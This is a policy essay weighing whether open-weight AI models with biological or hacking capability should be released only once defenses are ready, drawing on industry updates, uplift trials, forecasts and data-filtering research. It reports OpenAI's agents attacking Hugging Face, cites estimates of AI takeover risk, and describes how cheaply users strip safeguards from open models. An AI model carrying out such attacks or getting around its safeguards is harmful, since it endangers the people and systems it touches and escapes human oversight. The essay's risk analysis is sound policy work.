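By May 22, when Anthropic published an update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. People couldn't verify, report and repair the flaws as fast as they were being found. According to a summary of the update on longform.social, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs in open-source software to the programs' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

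The field customarily allows about ninety days for a repair, so the low share after six weeks doesn't show that the project failed. But outsiders have found the project hard to judge. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had not updated its public list of disclosures between May 22 and about the start of September.

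Defenders with early access found software problems far faster than they could repair them, even though software has vendors and cheap patches, which pandemic defense lacks. If a model identified every weakness in a country's pandemic defenses, the country would know what else it needed to buy, but the weaknesses would remain.

Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so it never tied open release to any of this. Wider access didn't depend on patching either. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, powered by its new frontier model* reports that the company planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Anthropic was preparing filters for the model while its partners worked on their software, and only the filters could have shown whether the public version was safe to offer.

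### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI set a closer precedent for open release in August 2026, because it intended to publish its model's weights. On August 14 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, not its knowledge of biology. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. His employer had worked with Z.AI on the risk framework for open weights, so he wasn't a detached observer.

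Selected security partners got access in controlled settings, and Z.AI reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Other customers could still use GLM-5.3 through Z.AI's service from the day it was announced, with subscriptions starting at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The delay kept people from running the model privately and removing its safeguards.

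The two weeks themselves had no obvious benefit for defenders. Z.AI announced that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, a total that eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* also gives, but that work came before the announcement and so was not a result of the delay. Only 53 of the findings were public at launch, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Axios describes more than 1,000 of the vulnerabilities as critical or high severity, while My Big Plunge describes 1,097 as medium to high.

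IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Z.AI then published the weights roughly on schedule. On the download page, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The page includes benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so readers can't tell what the partners found or whether any finding could have stopped the release. The license requires some large hosting companies to undergo a security review by Z.AI, but this doesn't cover people running private copies. The page has recorded more than 410,000 downloads in one month.

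Z.AI made open release depend on its own testing rather than on whether software maintainers had patched the flaws its models had found. Thousands of those flaws were still under embargo. In a biological equivalent, Z.AI would check its model for two weeks and publish it while DNA suppliers were still installing their screening software.

GLM-5.3 also illustrates two of Toner's concerns. On Z.AI's own tests, which nobody had independently verified at launch, it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities (84.5% against 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). Less than five months after Glasswing began, the buffer had perhaps run out for the first skill but not the second. Z.AI achieved this by giving additional training to GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, rather than training a new base model.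 The additional training more than doubled the score on the attack test. A skilled team elsewhere could in principle have done something similar with its own copy, so a buffer can disappear even if no new model is released.

A partner list also leaves some defenders out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, safeguards on leading American models blocked Hugging Face from using them to investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model. During a buffer, an unvetted defender may likewise have to rely on models that are already open.

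### OpenAI's biodefense plan

OpenAI has applied Toner's reasoning to biology, though it doesn't use her term. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research and drug discovery, and in May it announced Rosalind Biodefense, a program that gives trusted developers access to build pandemic defenses. Its June action plan extends this to a wider strategy. OpenAI expects biological capabilities to keep spreading, and wants its partners to build defenses before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm.

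The eligible users are government science and public health teams, national laboratories, defense research organizations, trusted academic groups, responsible companies and biosecurity non-profits. OpenAI doesn't name any recipients in the plan. It monitors use of the models, can narrow or revoke access, and prohibits uses such as designing dangerous gain-of-function experiments, which can make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The plan has no end date, so it offers continuing access to a closed model rather than a step toward publishing one. OpenAI doesn't mention open weights in the plan.

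OpenAI's planned work covers more of the path to harm than Toner's list did. The company wants to support vaccine and drug research, metagenomic sequencing, diagnostics, better respirators and cleaner indoor air, and it mentions improving synthesis screening. As of June it had no results to report. It promised to measure whether its tools improve readiness, using exercises and trials with expert review, and to publish high-level findings where safe. It didn't set targets for how early a system should detect an outbreak or how many workers should have respirators.

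OpenAI acknowledges that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and public trust. It asks governments to pay for much of this, including testing facilities and manufacturing capacity. Its plan doesn't include an estimate of when an open model will match GPT-Rosalind, so a laboratory that expects to need two years to deploy a detection system can't tell from the plan whether that is soon enough.

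## The case against making open release wait

A readiness condition and a limited delay both assume that withholding a biologically capable model does more good than harm. People who reject this assumption give reasons that are not always consistent with each other. Some think open models protect the public. Others think the weights matter little compared with laboratory materials, or that the benefits justify the deaths a release would cause. Some researchers also hope developers can publish models without dangerous biological knowledge, though such models would be of little use to a laboratory trying to stop a virus.

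### Open models as a defense

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published a letter asking American policymakers not to restrict open weights. Microsoft organized it, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The letter had 25 signatories at launch (Indian Express, *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*) and 77 a few days later (PPC Land, *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*). Willison counted 235 by August 2.

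Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* attributes the letter to the release of Kimi K3 rather than to biology. Kimi K3, a cheap Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models while the Trump administration was considering action against models like it. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, initially stayed out but signed over the weekend, while Anthropic didn't sign.

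Most of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply without depending on a single supplier. On safety, they concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need comparably capable models, and that many independent teams will find and fix more flaws than one company could. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they malfunction.

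That month's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave the signatories a good example. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 couldn't identify Hugging Face's activity as defensive. He said Hugging Face contained the attack "very quickly" with the open model GLM-5.2. Mint's *Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir launch AI safety pact after rogue OpenAI cyberattack* reports that dozens of companies then formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build open-source security tools, and that Nvidia cited the incident as proof that defenders need open frontier systems.

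The letter never mentions biology, but part of the Hugging Face story could happen there too. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks. During an outbreak, a public health laboratory that has no special agreement with an AI company might get no help from Fable in understanding an unfamiliar virus, whereas an open model would answer its questions. Vetted access solves this problem only for laboratories that obtained it beforehand.

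But Hugging Face could act on the model's analysis immediately, because both the attack and the defense took place in software. The laboratory would have a better description of the virus, and the country would still need tests, respirators and eventually a vaccine. Having thousands of teams look for weaknesses also helps less in biology, which, as Kaufman argued, lacks quick patches. This is roughly why Amodei replied that biology may favor attackers.

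The demand for comparable ability also needs qualifying. GLM-5.2 was already public when Hugging Face needed it, so a readiness condition on later models would not have taken it away. If the strongest models stay closed and their safeguards hold, an ordinary attacker is also limited to older open models, which leaves attacker and defender about even. Hugging Face was at a disadvantage because its attackers were a leading company's own models. The biological equivalent would be an attacker who had stolen a closed model or bypassed its filters.

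The warning about single points of failure therefore applies here better than the rest of the letter does. If thieves copied a closed bio-capable model, they would have everything open release would have given them, while most defenders would still not have the model. The best reply is that a theft might never happen, and the thieves might keep the copy to themselves, whereas publication certainly gives the model to every attacker. Companies can also reduce the imbalance by giving more defenders access in advance, without publishing the model.

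### Controlling materials instead of models

A person with perfect instructions for making a virus still needs DNA, equipment and laboratory skill. If these are the real barriers, governments should control them rather than the models.

Checks on DNA orders work against someone using an open model, a stolen closed model, a published design tool or no AI at all. They remain useful whichever company or country leads in AI, and they don't give a few companies control over who may use advanced models. Laboratory work also takes time and leaves traces such as orders and deliveries, so the authorities have a chance to intervene. Some people who want limits on open release also value these controls. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for more rigorous DNA screening because AI is lowering the barrier to expert knowledge.

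How convincing the argument is depends on whether the barriers already work by themselves or need someone to enforce them.

The need for laboratory skill is a barrier that nobody has to enforce. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI models from 2025 did no better than novices with only the internet, which suggests that the barrier was still serious then. But it is also the barrier that AI models are most likely to lower. A model that can work out why an experiment failed supplies some of the skill that a novice lacks, and the newest closed models already outscore experts on written troubleshooting questions. How much protection the barrier still offers therefore depends on how well that ability carries over to laboratory work.

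Access to DNA is different because suppliers have to check orders, and governments have to make sure that they do. If those checks are what makes a published model safe, they need to be working before its developer publishes it, so the chokepoint argument becomes a readiness condition with a single requirement. Its supporters can avoid this conclusion only by saying that governments should improve the checks anyway, but that release should not wait for them.

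Better checks reduce the harm from release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there would be one serious attempt per decade without an open bio-capable model and three with it. If screening stops 80% of them, release raises the expected number of successful attempts from 0.2 to 0.6 per decade. If screening stops 98%, the number rises from 0.02 to 0.06. Release triples the expected number in both cases, but the increase is ten times smaller with the better screening. Some increase is small enough to accept, and a supporter of the argument should be willing to say how small.

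The best reply to the argument is that controls on materials may stop working. They depend on the dangerous steps being slow, visible and hard to do without outside suppliers. If those steps become quick and cheap enough to do unnoticed, governments will have little left to control, and any published weights will still be in circulation. The developer of a closed model could still tighten its filters. So even someone who thinks materials matter most has a reason to apply a stricter standard to publishing weights than to offering the same model as a monitored service.

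### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths and the benefits

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with bioweapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He still thought the benefits of publishing them probably outweighed this harm.

His estimate compares a world where such models are open with one where they are all closed and have good safeguards. Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster, so in most years nobody would die.

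The inputs he gives don't quite produce his total. He says that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and that open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000

expected deaths a year, less than a third of his figure. To reach 100,000 with a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year. With the chance left at 0.1%, the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. A combination such as 0.2% and 50 million also works. Greenblatt may well have had something like this in mind, because he stresses that a few pandemics could be far worse than the typical one and that one publicized attack might inspire others. But he doesn't show the calculation, and he calls the estimate quite uncertain. It depends heavily on how many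 slightly competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows.

Greenblatt then converts the deaths into money. At 1 million to 10 million dollars per life, a range meant to include wider economic damage, 100,000 deaths cost 100 billion to 1 trillion dollars a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are worth this much. Openness would have to raise economic output by around 0.1% to 1%, compared with offering the same model as a closed service. If the expected toll is 30,000, the required gain falls to about 0.03% to 0.3%. The July letter gives no figure for the economic gains it describes, so its case can't be checked against either range.

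The danger from much more powerful AI systems later on changes the balance for Greenblatt. He thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that such systems take control from humans, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from AI takeover and other causes. Open weights might reduce this danger because safety researchers outside the companies can retrain the models however they like, use versions without refusals and study what happens inside them. Open release also lets the public see what AI can do, which may lead to more preparation.

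On Greenblatt's figures, the reduction wouldn't have to be large. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, and 100,000 is one part in 16,000 of that. A year of open release would save more lives than it took if it lowered the later toll by more than that fraction. This makes the argument powerful for anyone who shares his view of the later risk, but very hard to test, since nobody can measure an effect that small. If open release instead raised the later toll by the same fraction, the harm would double. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could also help outsiders speed up AI development, which he thinks is probably bad.

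The best reply is that safety researchers could get most of the benefit without open weights. AI companies could give them deeper access to closed models, and Greenblatt agrees that this would make open weights substantially less valuable. A reader of his post pointed out that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If this is typical, developers could publish small models, which take longer to become dangerous, and hold back the largest without losing much safety research. Greenblatt's answer depends on outside researchers using large models more as the tools for working with them improve.

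The deaths are a large harm and the benefit is uncertain, so he explicitly doesn't advocate publishing such models. He thinks a company that published one without a decision from an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, would be acting unilaterally and aggressively. He concludes only that people who worry most about AI takeover should not campaign against these releases on the grounds that they do more harm than good.

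He would also change his mind about more capable models. He thinks open release will probably be bad once models can do any of the following:

- significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast
- survive, copy themselves and adapt without human help
- significantly speed up research on bioweapons, instead of only helping amateurs with existing ones.

Even below those levels, solving the problem of AI takeover would reduce the benefits of open release, perhaps so much that they would no longer justify the biological deaths.

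The argument therefore covers a limited range of models, and frontier models may be moving beyond it. Willison noted that by August 2026 Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with Claude. That figure doesn't measure how fast algorithms improve, so it doesn't show that Greenblatt's first limit has been passed. Anthropic also reports that its own models' margin on bioweapons research has been shrinking. Open models trail closed ones, but a developer that relied on Greenblatt's 2025 reasoning to publish a model today would first have to show that the model was still below all three limits.

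### Removing the dangerous knowledge

If a developer could publish a model that was good at everything except making biological weapons, there would be much less reason to wait for biodefense. Keeping the model from learning the dangerous material is a more promising way to do this than training it to refuse, because users can undo refusal training.

The main public test is reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). It compared several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some trained on ordinary data and others on data without documents about hazardous biology. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats. They also showed substantial resistance to relearning the material when trained on about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of the missing kind of text, more than ten times as much retraining as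 earlier safeguards could withstand. Retraining on harmless, unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

Filtering also took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss in unrelated abilities. But it may still have removed useful knowledge. The stronger filter removed more than 8% of the documents from the main training data, because the researchers preferred removing too much to removing too little. They also left virology and medical genomics out of their test of harmless biology, because those subjects overlap so much with hazardous biology. Vaccine researchers would care about those subjects. Filtering therefore weakens the claim that open models help defenders, at least in biology, so a developer can't fully rely on both filtering and the benefit to defenders when arguing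 for the release of the same model.

The most important limitation is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered the threat-related questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding another safeguard prevented this, but none of the combinations they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. They note that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is a fair point about single facts, but it is less reassuring about a capable model that can read a hundred papers and put together a plan.

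Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost between 100 and 200 dollars at an assumed three to five dollars per chip per hour. The models resisted this attack, so breaking them would cost more, but nobody knows how much more. The most an attacker would pay to restore a missing ability is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. If that cost falls tenfold every two years, as the comparison between GPT-3 and Mosaic's cheaper equivalent suggested, even perfect filtering would only delay attackers, because a model that costs 10 million dollars to train today would cost about 300,000 in three years.

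A developer that filters its training data also has no unfiltered model to offer trusted users unless it trains a second one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to avoid this, which is to store each sensitive subject in a separate part of the model that the developer can delete. The subjects tested were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. With a part deleted, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model that had never been trained on it, and its general performance stayed close to normal. The method worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap in subject performance between models with and without the relevant part grew with model size.

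This trend is encouraging, because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would work least well on the models that matter most. But the attack in these experiments was mild. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a better-equipped attacker could recover some of the ability even from a filtered model. They measured how well the models predicted text rather than whether anyone could use them to do laboratory work. They also don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant would weaken the separation.

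Some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge, because much of what someone needs to know to make a vaccine also helps in making a weapon. A model that is good at cell biology may also be able to work out part of what its developer removed. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a similar design for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text. In that design, deleting the hazardous parts leaves some dangerous knowledge in the rest of the model, so the developer then has to remove that too.

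No company has shown publicly that these methods work in a leading model. Anthropic collaborated on the modular method, but its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI wrote that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work, so outsiders can't judge how well they do it.

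If modular training worked at full scale, a developer could publish the general model immediately and offer the virology part to vetted laboratories. A readiness condition would then apply only to the virology part, and the startups and universities in the July letter would lose very little. This would largely remove one of the main objections to waiting. Until modular training works at that scale, a developer that says it has removed the dangerous knowledge should have to show how its model performs after a well-funded team has tried to restore it.

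### What opponents of a condition would still accept

Someone can reject a readiness condition and still want precautions before a model is published. The July letter's signatories support rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm, and they ask governments to invest in shared tools for this work. They don't call for mandatory testing, which Amodei wants, or say what result should stop a release.

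Greenblatt thinks a company publishing a model that might help amateurs should at least filter virology out of the training data, publicly support better DNA screening, and test its models properly, with independent experts free to comment in public. He would consider release without a serious effort of this kind unacceptable, even though he thinks the release itself might do more good than harm.

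People who want to control materials should be the most willing to pay for defenses, because they rely on them. They can support compulsory screening and money to enforce it without agreeing that a model must wait for either. Özcan and colleagues go further, proposing a tiered approach with stricter conditions for more advanced systems and some weights available only to verified users. This approach could suit opponents of a general rule who accept that a few models are exceptional.

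The harder case is a model that fails its tests. The letter's signatories object to "premature restrictions" and want protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". Small incidents often provide such evidence in computer security, but the first clear demonstration of harm in biology could be a pandemic.

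## How much open release adds to biological risk

A readiness condition deprives people of a useful model for as long as it lasts. This is justified only if open release adds risk that the defenses would remove. Waiting achieves little if release adds almost no risk. If release adds a great deal of risk but DNA checks and respirators would hardly reduce it, waiting for them only postpones the harm.

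Researchers estimate the risk added by open release by watching volunteers use AI models, testing the models directly and asking experts for forecasts. There have been too few biological attacks to measure the added risk by counting attacks with and without open models.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's trial, the largest of its kind so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned half of them to use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and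 OpenAI, without the automatic safety filters that apply to public users. Switching off the filters made the trial more relevant to open release.

The tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. Participants got goals without instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

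These numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Most of the trial's other measures favored the model group. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Because so few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a reduced chance of success and a considerably increased one,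 but an effect much larger than 2.62 would be hard to reconcile with the results.

In the participants' conversations, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which may help explain why they helped only modestly. People with models first requested materials sooner than the others did, but asked for the right ones about as often. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and what healthy ones look like.

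The trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to carry out the whole process. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions, whereas a determined attacker could take years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

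### Novices at a desk

Models from the same period looked much more useful for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices with and without AI models on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tests, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks. After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

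The table lists some of the scores alongside the laboratory results. The laboratory figures are the shares of people who succeeded, and the other figures are average scores.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory sequence (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing human cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
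| Questions about human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Long virology design task (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On the troubleshooting questions, the novices with models also beat the experts, who averaged 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, which makes the novices look better by comparison. The written results also come from very few people.

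A likely reason the two studies' results point in different directions is that written questions leave out much of what a novice has to do. For a written question, an expert has already noticed that something went wrong, described it in technical terms and listed some possible answers. A novice in a laboratory may not realize that the cells are dying. Even one who does has to describe the problem, recognize a wrong answer from the model and then carry out the right one by hand. The age of the models can't explain the difference, because OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were available in both studies.

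The result of the long design task fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main scientific paper on the problem, and the models provided no advantage. This suggests that much of the models' benefit on the other tests came from finding and interpreting information. The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

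The laboratory trial is the better guide to what novices could do with AI in 2025, because an attacker would have to do laboratory work. But the written tests give a reason to expect that the trial's result won't last. On many of these tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them, so the models had knowledge that the novices failed to draw out. Users may get better at drawing it out, and newer models may need less prompting.

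### Newer models and trained biologists

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, and the nearest substitute is a set of forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 77 people before and after they learned Active Site's results. Some were virologists or biosecurity experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the novices with models to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%.

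After learning that they had overestimated the models, the forecasters gave more cautious numbers. They expected a repeat of the trial to find a success rate of 7% with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have also underestimated AI models, expecting them to take years longer than they did to match virologists on written tests, so their forecasts are a poor substitute for running the trial again.

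Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices, since they already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a planning exercise with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those who used AI models averaged 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although none of the plans was fully viable. The exercise took place on paper, and no public trial seems to have tested whether models help experienced biologists in a laboratory.

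The sceptical view of AI and biological weapons is also dated. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate one. That conclusion applied to language models that lacked specialized biological data or abilities and couldn't interact with the other stages of making a weapon. It was reasonable in 2024, but general models have since begun to rebuild specialist biological tools. The paper's criticism that researchers had hardly studied how AI affects the whole chain from idea to attack still holds.

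### What open-weight models can do

The laboratory trial used only closed models, so its implications for open release depend on how far open models have caught up. They have probably overtaken the models that the novices used. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025 that is newer than every model in the trial. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro 90.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 90.9%, effectively a tie.

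CAISI tested the model's ability in software, hacking, mathematics and general science, but not in virology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the biological tasks with possible harmful uses. Steph Guerra, who led similar tests at RAND, describes the open-weight models her team evaluated as "quite comparable" to frontier models.

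Models vary widely in what they refuse. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared how 52 open and closed models handled requests they should decline, and the results spanned more than 90 percentage points. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, though less often than the other Chinese models it tested. CAISI graded whether the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a high score could include wrong answers.

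For open weights, these differences mostly matter for people who use the model without modifying it. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers from the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that users could modify all of them to bypass their safety protections. Guerra's team found that removing safeguards was cheap and within the reach of many capable actors. CSIS notes that only a handful of biological design tools have any such safeguards, and that users have already defeated those on the first version of Evo.

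Less is known about the strongest open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks but fell well short of the best American models. Those results don't establish how good Kimi K3 is at virology. Developers have often done little to fill such gaps. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for evaluating open-weight models. Of the 37 model families it checked, released between January 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

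### The marginal risk of one more release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know what it would add to what is already public. OpenAI tested this by comparing a specially trained version of gpt-oss with existing open models. On four of SecureBio's tests, that version scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download.

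The true difference may have been smaller still, because OpenAI hadn't given R1 the same extra training. OpenAI also found that roughly halving several biological datasets in gpt-oss's initial training made no substantial difference to the model's performance in biology. Such light filtering evidently doesn't achieve what O'Brien and colleagues did by removing hazardous documents far more thoroughly.

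Uplift trials don't usually measure marginal risk in this sense. Active Site and Zhang's team compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet, but anyone who downloads next year's model could have downloaded GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 instead. To learn what a new release would add, researchers would have to give the comparison group the best open model already available. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller, so detecting it would take many more volunteers.

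The added risk of publishing also depends on how well safeguards on closed models block the same help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of the participants using models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. If closed models are that easy to misuse, publishing their weights gives an attacker little new help. But Fable's biology filters suggest that safeguards on closed models have improved since mid-2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking tests. Better safeguards on closed models lower the total risk, but they also increase how much risk an equally capable open model adds.

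Guerra says it is very hard to test how much any model adds across the whole path from getting information to releasing a biological agent. Estimates of the overall risk therefore still rely on expert judgment.

### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the largest collection of such judgments, a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised it under various assumptions about AI.

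The median expert estimate was initially 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test. In a separate scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. Adding two safeguards to this second scenario lowered the median to 0.4%.

One safeguard was a legal requirement, across the major economies, for DNA and RNA suppliers to check their customers and orders. The other combined protection of AI models against jailbreaks with a rule that frontier models must be proprietary, with closed weights. The experts' lower risk estimate therefore assumed that frontier weights stayed closed. The institute's list of key findings mentions only the jailbreak protection, and the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, refers only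 to "LLM safeguards". A reader who saw only those summaries could conclude that the lower estimate would still apply if companies published their weights.

Lower forecasts made later are another reason to treat the 1.5% figure with caution. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, the risk for 2028 should already have been about 1.5%. Yet the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed later gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event, and those who returned for the second survey lowered it to 0.2% after seeing the laboratory results. The two groups had different members, so the comparison is imperfect. But o3 was also one of the models the novices had in Active Site's laboratory, where it did little to raise their success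 rate. Matching virologists on a written test now looks like a weaker sign of danger than the experts assumed in 2025.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to consider a more worrying result, in which a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. The median forecast rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk. The risk may have risen less partly because the study's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents, which would happen whether or not novices had AI.

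### What a year's delay would avert

The influenza scenario can show roughly what is at stake in a year's delay. The yearly risk is 1.25% without the two safeguards and 0.4% with them, so the difference is

1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85%,

or about one epidemic every 118 years. Suppose that holding back open release for a year secured this whole reduction. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the smallest number the survey counts, the delay would avert

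0.0085 × 100,000 = 850

deaths in expectation. If it killed 30 million, Greenblatt's figure for COVID-19, the delay would avert 255,000. His own estimate of 100,000 deaths a year would fit an average epidemic of about 12 million. In more than 99 years out of 100, though, the delay would make no difference to whether an epidemic happened.

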